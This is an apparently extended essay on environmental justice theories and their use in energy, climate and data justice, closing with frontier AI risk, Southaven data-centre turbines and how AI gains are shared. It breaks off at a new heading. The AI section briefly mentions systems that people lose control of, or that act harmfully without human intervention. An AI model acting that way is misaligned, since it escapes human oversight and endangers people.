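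Two tenants live in identical flats. One has a ten-year lease, and the landlord can evict the other at a month's notice. Ten years later, neither has had to move. But the threat of eviction shaped much of what the second tenant did. She never complained about the mould, didn't start an evening course in case she had to leave halfway through, and kept her savings in cash.

This helps with the question of whether the residents of town A suffered anything if the incinerator never made anyone ill. Wolff and de-Shalit need only say that the residents' health was less secure than it should have been, so they don't have to choose between Finkelstein and Perry. If the residents knew about the risk, they may also have kept their children indoors or put off having a baby.

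If they never heard about it, they didn't worry or change their plans. The only remaining claim is that their health was insecure, and Perry could object again that some of them were never going to fall ill. The idea is therefore most convincing when people know about a risk and have to arrange their lives around it.

It also needs a threshold. Nobody's health is perfectly secure, and the incinerator would add little to anyone's ordinary risk of cancer. Worry isn't a reliable guide to where to set it. A false rumour about leaks could keep every child in town C indoors, and they would really lose the chance to play outside, but they'd need trustworthy information rather than a better filter on the chimney.

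Wolff and de-Shalit call a disadvantage corrosive if it tends to cause others. Their examples are drug addiction, homelessness and perhaps uncontrollable debt. The widower who pays for cooling with his rent money could get into debt, lose his flat and end up somewhere hotter. A fertile functioning has the opposite effect. If the widower has friends nearby, one might let him sleep in a cooler room, and another might notice when he stops answering the phone. Wolff and de-Shalit think governments should give priority to preventing corrosive disadvantages and building fertile functionings. Schlosberg expects climate change to be corrosive, with its effects falling mostly on people who are already badly off.

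Some of this rests on 98 open-ended interviews with disadvantaged people and those who work with them. Wolff and de-Shalit did not claim that the interviews were statistically significant. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises the book but notes that there is little data for ranking people's disadvantages, and worries that governments could use this difficulty as an excuse to do little.

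### A fourth dimension or a better measure?

Capabilities seem to be a separate dimension of justice, by the same test that separated distribution, procedure and recognition. The city could spread heat and money equally, give the widower a fair hearing and treat him with complete respect, and he might still be unable to keep cool.

But that works only if distribution means shares of heat and money. If it means shares of capability, the widower has too small a share, and the failure is distributive after all. Robeyns relied on this wider meaning when she defended Sen against Fraser's criticism of distributive theories.

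Another reason not to count capabilities as a fourth dimension is that, while procedural justice specifies what officials owe people, such as notice and a hearing, the lack of a capability doesn't by itself show that anyone has wronged the person who lacks it. The widower's heart may have failed through bad luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the capability approach is not itself a theory of justice, because it needs a rule for distributing capabilities and an account of who has to provide them. Someone would still have to make Town A's case for equality, priority or a guaranteed minimum, with capabilities in place of cancer risks.

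A bolder view is that capabilities include all three dimensions. Schlosberg points out that Nussbaum's list already includes the social bases of self-respect (under affiliation) and political participation (under control over one's environment). On this view, a governor who chooses the incinerator's site by decree deprives the residents of a capability, and so do taxi drivers who make it humiliating to come from the Dump.

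Sen himself gave a good reason to resist this. Women tend to live longer than men who get the same medical care. Equalising the capability to live a long life would therefore mean giving men better care than women with the same illness, which Sen thought would be unfair. He concluded that capabilities describe people's opportunities but can't account for the fairness of a process.

Measuring capabilities also doesn't show which wrong has occurred. Suppose a city plants no trees in two districts, one because officials mistyped its postcode and the other because they think the immigrants who live there wouldn't look after trees. If the districts become equally hot, their residents have lost the same capability to keep cool. But only the second group has been treated with contempt, and correcting the postcode won't help them.

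Capabilities work best as a measure of what is distributed fairly or unfairly. They are a much better measure than counts of pollution sources or dollars, and they make the effects of exclusion and contempt easier to see. Procedure and recognition still need their own standards.

### Parity and equal capability

Fraser's standard of participatory parity often leads to the same verdicts as a concern for capabilities. Fleck argues that Fraser's criticisms of Sen are mistaken, that Robeyns is also mistaken about the advantages she claims for Sen, and that Fraser's and Sen's theories have very similar practical consequences. A hearing that many residents couldn't follow would be unjust under both theories.

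Fraser's parity and Nussbaum's capabilities differ when everyone is badly off. If the heat became dangerous for every household, people might still deal with one another as peers. Fraser does require that people have enough resources to be independent, which sets a kind of minimum, but parity is mainly about how people stand in relation to one another. Nussbaum's guarantee of life and bodily health addresses the danger directly, so people can object to it even if no one else is better off.

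Requiring equal capability can also demand too much. Few people would call it an injustice that one person can sing and another can't. Fraser would object only if society ranked singers above everyone else. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson takes a position between equal capability and Fraser's view, arguing that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and function as equal citizens. Despite his lecture's title, Sen never committed himself to equality. He asked what should be equal if anything should, while Nussbaum and Anderson both defend a sufficient minimum.

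### Who picks the list and how to measure it

Nussbaum defends her list by arguing that a life without any one of the ten capabilities would fall short of human dignity. She leaves the details to each country and says the list is open to revision. Critics reply that a philosopher shouldn't be choosing it at all. Sen refuses to endorse a fixed list and wants people to decide which capabilities matter by public reasoning, but he has never explained in detail how. Fleck points out that powerful groups in very unequal societies can impose their own priorities on that discussion. People also need education and a political voice to take part, which are among the capabilities under discussion.

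An authority can start with capabilities that almost nobody disputes, such as surviving a heat wave, and ask residents what is missing. Wolff and de-Shalit did something similar in their interviews, and argued for adding the capabilities to do good to others and to live within the law. This won't resolve every dispute. The philosopher Krushil Watene argues that the capabilities approach in its present form can't capture the physical and spiritual relationship that many Māori have with nature, and some Lakota could say the same about Lake Oahe.

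Measuring capabilities is hard because researchers can usually observe only functionings. A thermometer shows that the widower's flat is at 34°C, but not whether he could have cooled it. For some functionings this hardly matters. Almost nobody chooses heatstroke, so hospital admissions for it are good evidence that people couldn't keep cool. An empty seat on a planning board is much weaker evidence that the residents of A couldn't take part, since they may be ashamed to take it or may just prefer to stay at home.

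A city with a limited budget also has to weigh one capability against another. Nussbaum says that capabilities can't be traded off, which is little help to an official choosing between insulated roofs and a new clinic. Wolff and de-Shalit answer that disadvantages cluster. If the same households are worst off in health, housing and friendship, officials can identify them without agreeing on exactly how much each is worth.

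### Whether a community can have capabilities

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* lists individualism among the main criticisms of Sen. Nussbaum is an individualist on principle, and holds that communities matter only because of what they do for their members. Robeyns replies that the critics have confused two ideas. One can believe that only individuals matter morally in the end and still accept that they depend on groups for much of what they can do, such as having a conversation, which requires others who speak the same language.

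Suppose the sea is about to cover a small island, and a richer country gives every islander a house, a job and a vote, but scatters them across its cities. Each may end up above all of Nussbaum's minimum levels. Schlosberg would say the community has lost its ability to function. An individualist can agree that this is a loss, because the islanders valued living in that society and no longer can. The two views differ over whether the society had a claim to continue that didn't depend on what its members wanted.

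Giving the community such a claim would be risky. If most of the young people wanted to leave before the sea rose, a community capability could become a reason to keep them there, which is the danger critics saw in Taylor's defence of cultural survival. But leaving every choice to individuals also has a drawback, because once enough people have gone, an islander who wants to stay can't keep the school open by herself.

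## The three dimensions in energy, climate and data justice

Energy researchers would say that the widower who couldn't afford to cool his flat was in energy poverty, which means being unable to afford enough heating, cooling or power. Scholars of energy, climate and data have all borrowed the three-part scheme from environmental justice to describe problems like his. But the scheme grew out of disputes over things like landfills, where the people at risk live nearby and can complain. Energy systems, climate change and large collections of data can harm people who are far away, not yet born or unaware of the harm, so these scholars have had to alter the scheme.

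### From landfills to heating bills

McCauley, Heffron and colleagues brought the three dimensions into energy research in *Advancing energy justice* (2013), a four-page law journal article. They called distribution, procedure and recognition a "triumvirate of tenets", and energy scholars have used the term "tenets" since. They adopted the philosophy of environmental justice largely unchanged, but applied it to the whole energy system, from production to consumption. Their goal was safe, affordable and sustainable energy for everyone.

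One of McCauley and colleagues' examples was fuel poverty, the usual British term for being unable to afford a warm home. Part of the complaint is distributive, since poor people in draughty houses spend more of their income to keep warm. McCauley and colleagues also saw a failure of recognition. British governments had only recently begun to allow for old and ill people's need for warmer rooms. Officials had long treated people in fuel poverty as wasteful and ignorant, and had offered them information and subsidies without finding out why they used energy as they did.

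Their other example of misrecognition is less convincing. Regulators, wind companies and environmental groups often dismiss local opponents of wind farms as "NIMBYs" (from "not in my backyard"), meaning they are selfish and uninformed. The label is rude and sometimes false, but an insult in a planning dispute doesn't by itself stop anyone from taking part in social life as a peer. On Fraser's status model, the opponents would have a complaint if officials used the label as an excuse not to answer their objections.

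In 2016 Kirsten Jenkins, who had co-written the 2013 article, worked with others to turn the tenets into a sequence of steps they called "what, who and how". A researcher first identifies the concern (distribution), then the people it affects (recognition), and finally the possible remedies (procedure).

Wood objects that the sequence, though easy to follow, allows only distributive concerns. If taxi drivers refused to pick up people from the town known as the Dump, but the town had its fair share of money and clean air, a researcher following the steps would find nothing wrong at the first step and stop. The sequence reduces recognition to a list of who has been affected, and it treats procedure as a way of correcting shares rather than something people are owed. Jenkins and others later wrote that fair distribution depends on the other two tenets. Wood points out that this still leaves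 out the stigma that energy poverty itself can cause.

Wood also criticises how some energy scholars have promoted the scheme. They called earlier environmental and climate justice approaches "naïve" and recommended a "top-down" method aimed at policymakers, even though the scheme came from movements whose members were protesting that policymakers had shut them out. This is a fair criticism of how these scholars described the movements, but a weaker one of their strategy, because someone has to persuade the officials who set energy tariffs.

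### Ten definitions of recognition

Recognition has changed the most of the three tenets in the move to energy justice. Van Uffelen (2022), in *Revisiting recognition in energy justice*, reviewed 196 papers that used the term and found ten definitions. In 120 papers (61 per cent), recognition was at least partly procedural. It meant, for example, including everyone affected in a decision, or considering their needs and knowledge when making policy. Another common approach was to define recognition by whom it covers, such as vulnerable groups. Van Uffelen calls this circular because it doesn't explain what recognising a group involves. Twenty-seven papers didn't define recognition.

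Fraser's definition appeared in 64 papers, but only 25 applied it. Most of the others discussed who had taken part in decisions instead. Van Uffelen suspects that scholars have misread "participatory parity" as participation in decision-making, when Fraser meant being able to deal with others as a peer anywhere, including on a bus or in a classroom.

If recognition only means being included in decisions, energy scholars don't need a separate tenet for it. The review shows only how researchers use the word, so it doesn't prove David Miller's view that respect is partly a matter of fair procedure. But confusing recognition with inclusion can lead to bad advice. A tenant whose landlord treats everyone on a prepayment meter as a cheat won't get much help from an invitation to a consultation on energy policy.

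### Love, law and status order

Van Uffelen proposes her own definition, which combines Honneth's theory with Fraser's: recognition justice concerns "the adequate recognition of all actors through love, law, and status order". Love and law come from Honneth. The status order, Fraser's term for the ranking of kinds of people, replaces Honneth's narrower category of esteem.

Her examples show how this might apply to energy. High prices can prevent a family from making a comfortable, unstressed home, which she treats as a matter of love. A law that leaves lithium miners in unsafe conditions fails to recognise them as equals. When a government closes coal mines, the miners may feel that society no longer values their work.

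These examples show that recognition still overlaps with the other two dimensions. High prices are a distributive problem, even if they damage relationships. Van Uffelen's other example of misrecognition through law is a decision process that leaves citizens out, which is the usual example of procedural injustice. She also lets researchers choose between Fraser's test of parity and Honneth's test of a healthy relation to oneself. Researchers can therefore use her definition to classify complaints of misrecognition, but not to determine which are justified.

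Van Uffelen and Santos Ayllón (2025), in *Categorizing experiences of misrecognition in energy contexts*, divided each of the three categories into three more.

| Recognition through | What people want others to recognise them as |
|---|---|
| Love | Someone who loves and is loved; someone whose body is safe; someone who deserves the conditions for close relationships |
| Status order | Someone who contributes something of value; a member of a valued group; someone whose knowledge counts |
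| Law | A member of the legal community; a person of equal and intrinsic worth; someone able to make moral choices |

They tested this typology on seven interviews they had already carried out for other projects. Four were with people in the Netherlands, including residents affected by gas extraction and storage, and three were with people from British charities. The researcher who had developed the typology used it to mark passages about misrecognition. The other researcher marked passages without it, drawing categories from the interviews. Together they marked 238 passages at first, of which both had marked only 85. After two rounds of discussion, they agreed on 168 out of 212. Another 33 had been marked only with the typology, and 11 only without it.

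Van Uffelen and Santos Ayllón conclude that the typology helps researchers notice misrecognition they would otherwise miss, especially the kind that involves love, which accounted for 18 of the 33 extra passages. But a researcher with nine categories to fill may also see misrecognition where there is none. Their later agreement is not independent evidence, because they had already discussed their differences. The interviews contained examples of eight of the nine categories. The missing one was exclusion from the legal community, which is unsurprising because the sample included no refugees or other people without legal status.

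One resident described grandparents who no longer let their grandchildren visit because damage linked to the gas industry had made the house dangerous. The typology helps identify this loss, which a surveyor's estimate of cracked walls would leave out. But whether anyone misrecognised the grandparents depends on why the house was unsafe and how the authorities responded. Van Uffelen and Santos Ayllón claim only to classify experiences of misrecognition.

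### What the labels leave undecided

People can agree on which dimension of justice an issue falls under and still disagree about what justice requires. Wood gives the example of fuel poverty, which is a matter of distributive justice. A libertarian might think that people in cold homes have little claim on anyone else's money, while a utilitarian might help only those who would gain most from a warmer home.

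Energy scholars have seldom said which principle of justice they are using. *Revisiting the energy justice framework* (Van Uffelen, Taebi and Pesch, 2023) examined 179 case studies and found that all but four called something just or unjust or recommended a policy. Only 57 stated a principle that could support such a conclusion. In 25 of those, the principles came from a list that includes affordability and availability, but naming affordability as a principle doesn't explain why unaffordable energy is unjust. When a study states no principle, a reader who disagrees with its conclusion can't tell whether the disagreement is about the facts or about justice.

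*Strengthening the foundations of energy justice scholarship* (Wood, van Uffelen and colleagues, 2024) adds that not every conflict is about justice. For example, a company may call a tax unfair because it is expensive, and a researcher who classifies this complaint as "distributive injustice" has mistaken a bargaining position for a moral claim.

Some scholars responded to gaps in the scheme by adding tenets. According to *Towards an integrative understanding of multiple energy justices* (Baasch, 2023), Heffron and McCauley added restorative justice in 2017, and a cosmopolitan view of justice followed in 2019. Both later became part of the larger JUST framework, which also covers space and time.

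Restorative justice is about repairing past wrongs. The 2013 article mentioned Aristotle's distinction between distributing goods and correcting wrongs, but none of its three tenets dealt with correction. Adding restorative justice makes sense, because a household whose walls have cracked is owed something whether or not it's poorer than its neighbours. Repair can also be unfair. Wood and colleagues mention people living above a gas store who thought their compensation scheme treated households unequally and made claiming so much work that it became a burden.

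Cosmopolitanism is the view that all human beings belong, or should belong, to a single moral community. Van Uffelen and colleagues argue that this is a position on how widely justice applies, not another kind of justice, and they seem to be right. A miner in Chile who objects to the risks she bears for other people's car batteries is still making a distributive complaint, even if most of those people live in Europe.

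They recommend that anyone who makes a claim about justice state the principle behind it, whom it covers, its geographical scale, its time period, and its factual assumptions. One study they discuss recommends that Nordic countries include their "entire population" in electric vehicle policy, which leaves out foreigners and future generations.

### Who pays for a flooded island

Climate justice scholars can't leave those people out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted a three-part definition of climate justice in its 2022 report on impacts and adaptation. Distributive justice covers how burdens and benefits are divided among individuals, nations and generations. Procedural justice covers who decides and who takes part. Recognition means giving diverse cultures and perspectives basic respect, engagement and fair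 consideration. The IPCC mentions generations only under distribution. It also blurs recognition with procedure, much as the energy scholars did, because it defines recognition partly as engagement.

The argument over "loss and damage" involves all three dimensions. This is harm from climate change that people haven't been able to prevent or adapt to, such as the loss of a house to a flood or of farmland to the sea. Governments agreed to create a loss and damage fund at the COP27 climate talks in 2022 and formally established it a year later. SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026) quotes Rasel Babu, a 16-year-old from Bangladesh, as saying, "The floodwater swallows everything". He went to the COP31 talks in Antalya, Turkey, this November to tell delegates about floods on the river islands of the Brahmaputra.

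Thwaites (2025), in *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker*, makes the usual distributive complaint that the poorest communities have done least to cause climate change, can least afford to deal with it, and suffer first and worst. These three comparisons don't always imply that the same country should pay. The United States is responsible for about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted from fossil fuels, so it owes a great deal if polluters should pay. It pledged $17.5 million to the fund in 2023 and left the fund's board in 2025. China has emitted the second most, but the climate treaty classes it as a developing country, so it has no duty to contribute. Qatar is rich and has high emissions per person, but its total emissions are small, so it would owe far more if contributions were based on wealth than if they were based on total past emissions.

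Countries had pledged about $768 million to the loss and damage fund by mid-2025. In a widely cited estimate, Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino put the yearly cost of loss and damage in developing countries at between $290 billion and $580 billion by 2030. The fund set aside $250 million for its first round of grants, and SEJ reports that it received requests for $2.8 billion. If the fund gave every applicant the same share of its request, each would receive about nine cents on the dollar, which might leave all the projects unfinished.

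The fund's rules instead reserve at least half of the first round for the least developed countries and small island states. This gives priority to countries rather than households. The Bahamas, a small island state, has an income per head more than ten times that of Bangladesh, but national averages don't show how poor the people in a particular flooded village are.

The fund's procedure is better than its finances. Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on its board and developed countries hold 12. If the members can't reach a consensus, a decision needs four-fifths of the votes, so any six members can block it and neither group can pass anything alone. But the board only decides how to spend the money. It can't require contributions, which are voluntary. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that developed and developing countries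 disagreed in Antalya about the scale and predictability of support, and even about how far the decisions should mention these issues. The talks produced decisions on loss and damage but no agreement on a wider "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

Families on the Brahmaputra have no direct vote on these decisions. Their government represents them, but it may have other priorities. The all-affected principle applies to people, not just states, so a seat for Bangladesh would not be enough.

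The recognition complaint is partly about whether the money is called a gift or compensation. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they also decided, at rich countries' insistence, that its article on loss and damage gave no basis for "liability or compensation". A flooded family can buy the same food with either, but compensation is owed to them, whereas someone who receives a gift is expected to be grateful and the giver may stop whenever it likes.

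So far, poor countries have given up the claim to liability without getting much in return. Rich countries could reply that they will give more if nobody forces them to admit fault. If that were true, poor countries would have to choose between recognition and distribution, and some might sensibly take the money. In 2025 the International Court of Justice gave poor countries some leverage when it said in an advisory opinion that states which breach their climate obligations may owe full reparation, including compensation, if there is a sufficiently direct causal link to the harm.

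### People abroad and people not yet born

People in other countries can at least complain, through their government, a lawsuit or the climate summit in Antalya. The main obstacle they face is that many people think states owe much more to their own citizens than to foreigners. That may be right about help, since a government can reasonably build schools at home before it builds them abroad. But it doesn't entitle a government to harm foreigners, just as a father's right to feed his own children first doesn't entitle him to poison his neighbour's. This is one reason it matters so much whether loss and damage money is aid or compensation.

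People who aren't yet born can't complain, and even their distributive claim is hard to make. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that a large change in policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed if the policy hadn't changed. Suppose a woman born on an eroding island in 2200 says that our use of coal made her worse off. If we had given up coal, somebody else would have been born instead, so it's hard to say that she lost anything.

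This undermines complaints that compare her life with the one she would otherwise have had. She can still make the non-comparative complaint that nobody should have to live without safe drinking water, whatever the alternative was. A guaranteed minimum of capabilities would support that complaint, but not one from people who were well above the minimum when even better-off people could have existed instead. Parfit thought it would be worse to bring about the less fortunate population, even though no particular person could complain.

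Future people also can't take part in decisions, so someone has to act for them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court held that the national climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030, which threatened the future freedom of the young people who had sued. Those young people could say what they wanted, but a representative for people living in 2200 has to guess, and the people she represents can't remove her if she guesses wrong.

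Honneth's version of recognition fits future people badly, since they have no self-respect to damage yet, but institutions can still count them for less than people alive today. Economists who compare the cost of cutting emissions now with the later benefits often include a rate of pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight for each year it lies in the future. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used 0.1 per cent a year, which gives welfare a century from now about 90 per cent of the weight it would have today. The economist William Nordhaus has used 1.5 per cent, which gives it about 23 per cent.

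Stern's small discount allows for the chance that humanity won't survive. Nordhaus based his higher rate on the preferences people reveal when they save and invest. This is a reasonable way to predict how people will behave, but the people whose welfare the rate discounts had no part in those choices. If a planner gave the residents of one town less than a quarter of the weight given to everyone else because other people cared less about them, Fraser would surely call it misrecognition. Her standard of parity doesn't quite cover discounting the welfare of future people, because people who never live at the same time can't interact as peers.

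### Being seen in the data

Data can leave people out in a different way. Suppose the widower's city buys location records from phone companies to find out where people stay indoors during a heat wave, and sends staff to check on them. The widower has no mobile phone, so he isn't in the records. The records clearly show the family in the flat below, who have no residence permits and would much prefer not to appear.

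In *What is data justice?* (2017), Linnet Taylor, a researcher on data governance, defined data justice as fairness in how people are seen, represented and treated because of the digital data they produce. She proposed three pillars. The first is visibility, which includes being represented and having privacy. The second is engagement with technology, which means sharing in the benefits of data while remaining free to refuse a particular technology. The third is non-discrimination, including the ability to challenge biased uses of data. She drew on Sen's capabilities approach and on work about privacy and discrimination.

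In *Data justice for development* (2018), Richard Heeks and Jaco Renken started with three more familiar ideas. Instrumental data justice concerns whether people use data fairly, procedural data justice concerns whether they handle it fairly, and distributive data justice concerns who has data and rights over it. Heeks and Renken thought these ideas left out the social arrangements that make some people powerful, so they added structural data justice, which concerns whether a society has the institutions, relationships and knowledge people need to live well with data.

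In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a longer list in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*. David Leslie and colleagues named six pillars: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. They wanted organisations to consider whether they should collect the data at all, as well as whether a data project treats groups equally.

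| Framework | Distribution | Procedure | Recognition | No close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linnet Taylor | Sharing the benefits of data | Challenging bias | Being represented; non-discrimination | Privacy; freedom to refuse a technology |
| Heeks and Renken | Instrumental; distributive | Procedural | None by name | Structural |
| Alan Turing Institute | Access; equity | Participation | Identity; knowledge | Power |

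These categories match the three dimensions only roughly. Heeks and Renken use "distributive" for shares of data itself, but an environmental justice scholar would be more interested in what Heeks and Renken call instrumental justice, such as whether the city's staff reach the people in most danger. The Turing Institute's pillar of access also covers capabilities, recognition and repair. Discrimination can involve unequal shares as well as contempt.

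Shares also work differently for data. When town C sends its waste to town A, C no longer has it, but a phone company that gives the city a copy of its records still has them. Giving everybody a copy would make the shares equal, but it would badly harm the family downstairs.

Their complaint about privacy is the hardest to fit into the three dimensions. Suppose the city holds a fair vote, tracks everyone's phone equally and speaks of all its residents with respect. A resident could still object that nobody should be tracking her. We could reasonably call the loss of privacy a burden, like smoke, and say that everyone's share is too high, which would make this a non-comparative distributive complaint. But we would still need a theory of privacy to explain why being watched is a burden even when nothing else happens as a result.

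Structure and power fail to fit for a different reason. They refer to the conditions that produce unfair shares, unfair decisions and contempt. Young thought theorists of distribution neglected these conditions. A phone company that holds everyone's records can charge the city what it likes and decide which questions researchers may study. Knowing about this power helps explain an injustice, but we need one of the other standards to say what is unjust about it.

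### Auditing an algorithm where it operates

Bogdana Rakova and Roel Dobbe drew on environmental justice in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (2023) to propose audits that treat an algorithm as part of the society and natural surroundings in which it operates. An auditor of the city's heat-wave system would probably check whether it made more mistakes about some districts or ethnic groups than others. Rakova and Dobbe argued that this is too narrow. Harm may come from the way the algorithm, the society and the surroundings interact, and an auditor who examined only the software would miss it.

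They recommended widening what goes into an audit and opening up its results, so that affected communities can contribute what they know and use the findings. They also recommended giving people a meaningful way to seek redress, and having auditors study effects in particular places, with attention to the relationships among the people there. They turned these three recommendations into questions for the different groups involved.

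In the widower's city, such an audit might begin with his neighbours, who know that he has no phone. The auditors might then check whether the data centre that runs the system takes water or power from a district already short of them. They would also examine what happens when the system misses someone, including whether the family can complain and whether anyone has to answer. An ordinary audit could find the system equally accurate for every ethnic group without examining any of this.

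The approach brings procedure and recognition into auditing, which often consists of comparing error rates. It also makes an audit much harder to finish. Almost any system depends on mines, power stations and cables, and an auditor who follows every connection may never reach a conclusion that a regulator can enforce. Rakova and Dobbe proposed a method but did not test it, so it's still unclear whether auditors who used their questions would find more harm or get more of it put right.

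### What the three fields added and dropped

Energy scholars had to add repair as a dimension because the original scheme had no separate place for compensating people for past wrongs. They also tried to add a global outlook, but this applies the three dimensions to more people without creating a new one. Many of them dropped the causal links between the dimensions, and so lost much of what Fraser meant by recognition.

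Climate justice mainly added responsibility for past emissions and duties to people who don't exist yet. Its scholars can't assume that the people harmed can attend a hearing, or even that they would have existed under a different policy. Liability would make payments into the loss and damage fund a debt rather than a donation, but governments have excluded it.

Data justice scholars added that people can have a claim to be left alone. Residents of Kettleman City wanted officials to notice them, and the widower would too, but the family downstairs wants to go unnoticed. Heeks and Renken did not list recognition by name. Data justice scholars also paid less attention to the places where data systems use water and power, until researchers like Rakova and Dobbe brought them back into the discussion.

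## Whether frontier AI risk is an unequal burden

Frontier AI risk is the chance of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. Someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, a system might fail badly in an important job, or people might lose control of a system that acts against their interests. People in one town could compare their risk with another town's, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no better-off group to compare with.

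Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began selling shares to the public in November 2026. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Risks of all kinds take up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). One is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

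Anthropic's IPO filing warns that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence of how likely such harm is, because companies list even remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's safety researchers, has estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

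### Turbines in Southaven

The data centres behind these systems impose a more familiar burden. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid couldn't deliver enough electricity in time, so the company ran gas turbines on trailers just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that state regulators had counted 69 of them by July 2026.

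About 94 per cent of the people living within five miles on the Tennessee side are Black, according to Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026). On the Mississippi side, Gaffney met Taylor Logsdon, who bought her house for $79,000 about 11 years ago. Her children say the noise keeps them awake. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she doubts they could afford to move.

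Most of the gains go elsewhere. SpaceX's sale of shares in June briefly took Musk's estimated fortune above $1 trillion. Memphis, which hosts xAI's first data centre, has gained some infrastructure. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was spending $35 million on a substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant to support the city's utility. But that does little for Logsdon, who lives in another state.

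The amount of harm the turbines do is less certain. Lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, say in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) that the Southaven plant can emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but that is its capacity, not a measurement. The Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* reports that researchers found peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the first Memphis data centre rose by 79 per cent after it opened. Other researchers found that the air there got only slightly worse. Both could be right, because a peak can rise sharply while the average barely changes. The air was already bad, so people living there have the same reason as town A's residents to object to even a small addition.

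Mississippi's regulator had exempted the turbines from permits because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. The NAACP sued in April. The US Justice Department tried to end the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security, since the Pentagon uses Grok. This is an argument about the total, like the one for building the incinerator in town A. Even if the whole country benefits, the country could pay for pollution controls instead of leaving Southaven's residents to breathe the exhaust.

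The court refused to dismiss the case, and on 30 October the judge also rejected xAI's claim that the turbines were exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The company has agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, 2026). But state officials have upheld its permit for 41 permanent ones (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026).

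Many other towns are trying to keep data centres out. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77 per cent of voters opposed development. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' worries about water, electricity and noise, as well as the jobs and tax revenue a data centre can bring. As with the incinerator, a town that rejects a data centre may send it to a poorer town that needs the money more.

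Frontier AI risk isn't tied to a location the way data centre noise is. Voters in Granville, Ohio, banned data centres outright, which will spare them the noise but won't protect them if a model trained elsewhere helps someone start a pandemic.

### Equal danger and concentrated gains

People who face the same danger may get very different rewards. Under Wenz's principle that burdens should be proportional to benefits, an equal risk is unfair if a few people take most of the profit.

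The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion and each of its seven founders held about $20 billion in shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google together held about $316 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, though the pledges aren't legally binding. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, and shares and options awarded to staff were worth nearly $250 billion at the offer price, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). Many people with pensions own a little of Anthropic through Amazon and Google, but the poorest people in the world own none of it.

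However, profits can be a poor measure of who gains from an invention. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States since the Second World War had kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value they created, counting only profits above the normal return on a risky investment. Most of the rest went to customers, through lower prices and better products. The NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that innovators capture about 7 per cent of the value at first, but their overall share is lower because their extra profits shrink as competitors catch up, while the public goes on benefiting.

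As a rough illustration, suppose Anthropic's $1.1 trillion is 2.2 per cent of the value its technology will create. The total would be $50 trillion, and the public's part would be about $6,000 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Dividing up the company would give them about $134 each. If AI follows Nordhaus's pattern, a poor person should care much more about whether she can use it than about who owns it.

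AI may not follow the pattern. Nordhaus's figure is an average over many industries and half a century, and it doesn't subtract harm to third parties. Unlike a photocopier, which replaced one office task, a system that could do most jobs might move a large part of the world's wages to its owners, who would then keep far more than 2.2 per cent.

The public's share of the gains won't be divided equally either. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used AI, compared with 14 per cent in poorer ones. Still, some of the gains reach poorer countries. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians whose work an AI model checked made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Their patients didn't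 recover measurably better, though, and OpenAI had an interest in the result.

The ownership of AI companies is extremely unequal, but that alone doesn't show that the risk is unfair. Rawls's difference principle would allow the founders their billions if no other arrangement would leave the worst-off people better off, counting the risk as well as the money. Nobody yet knows whether such an arrangement exists.

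### When the same disaster hurts some people more

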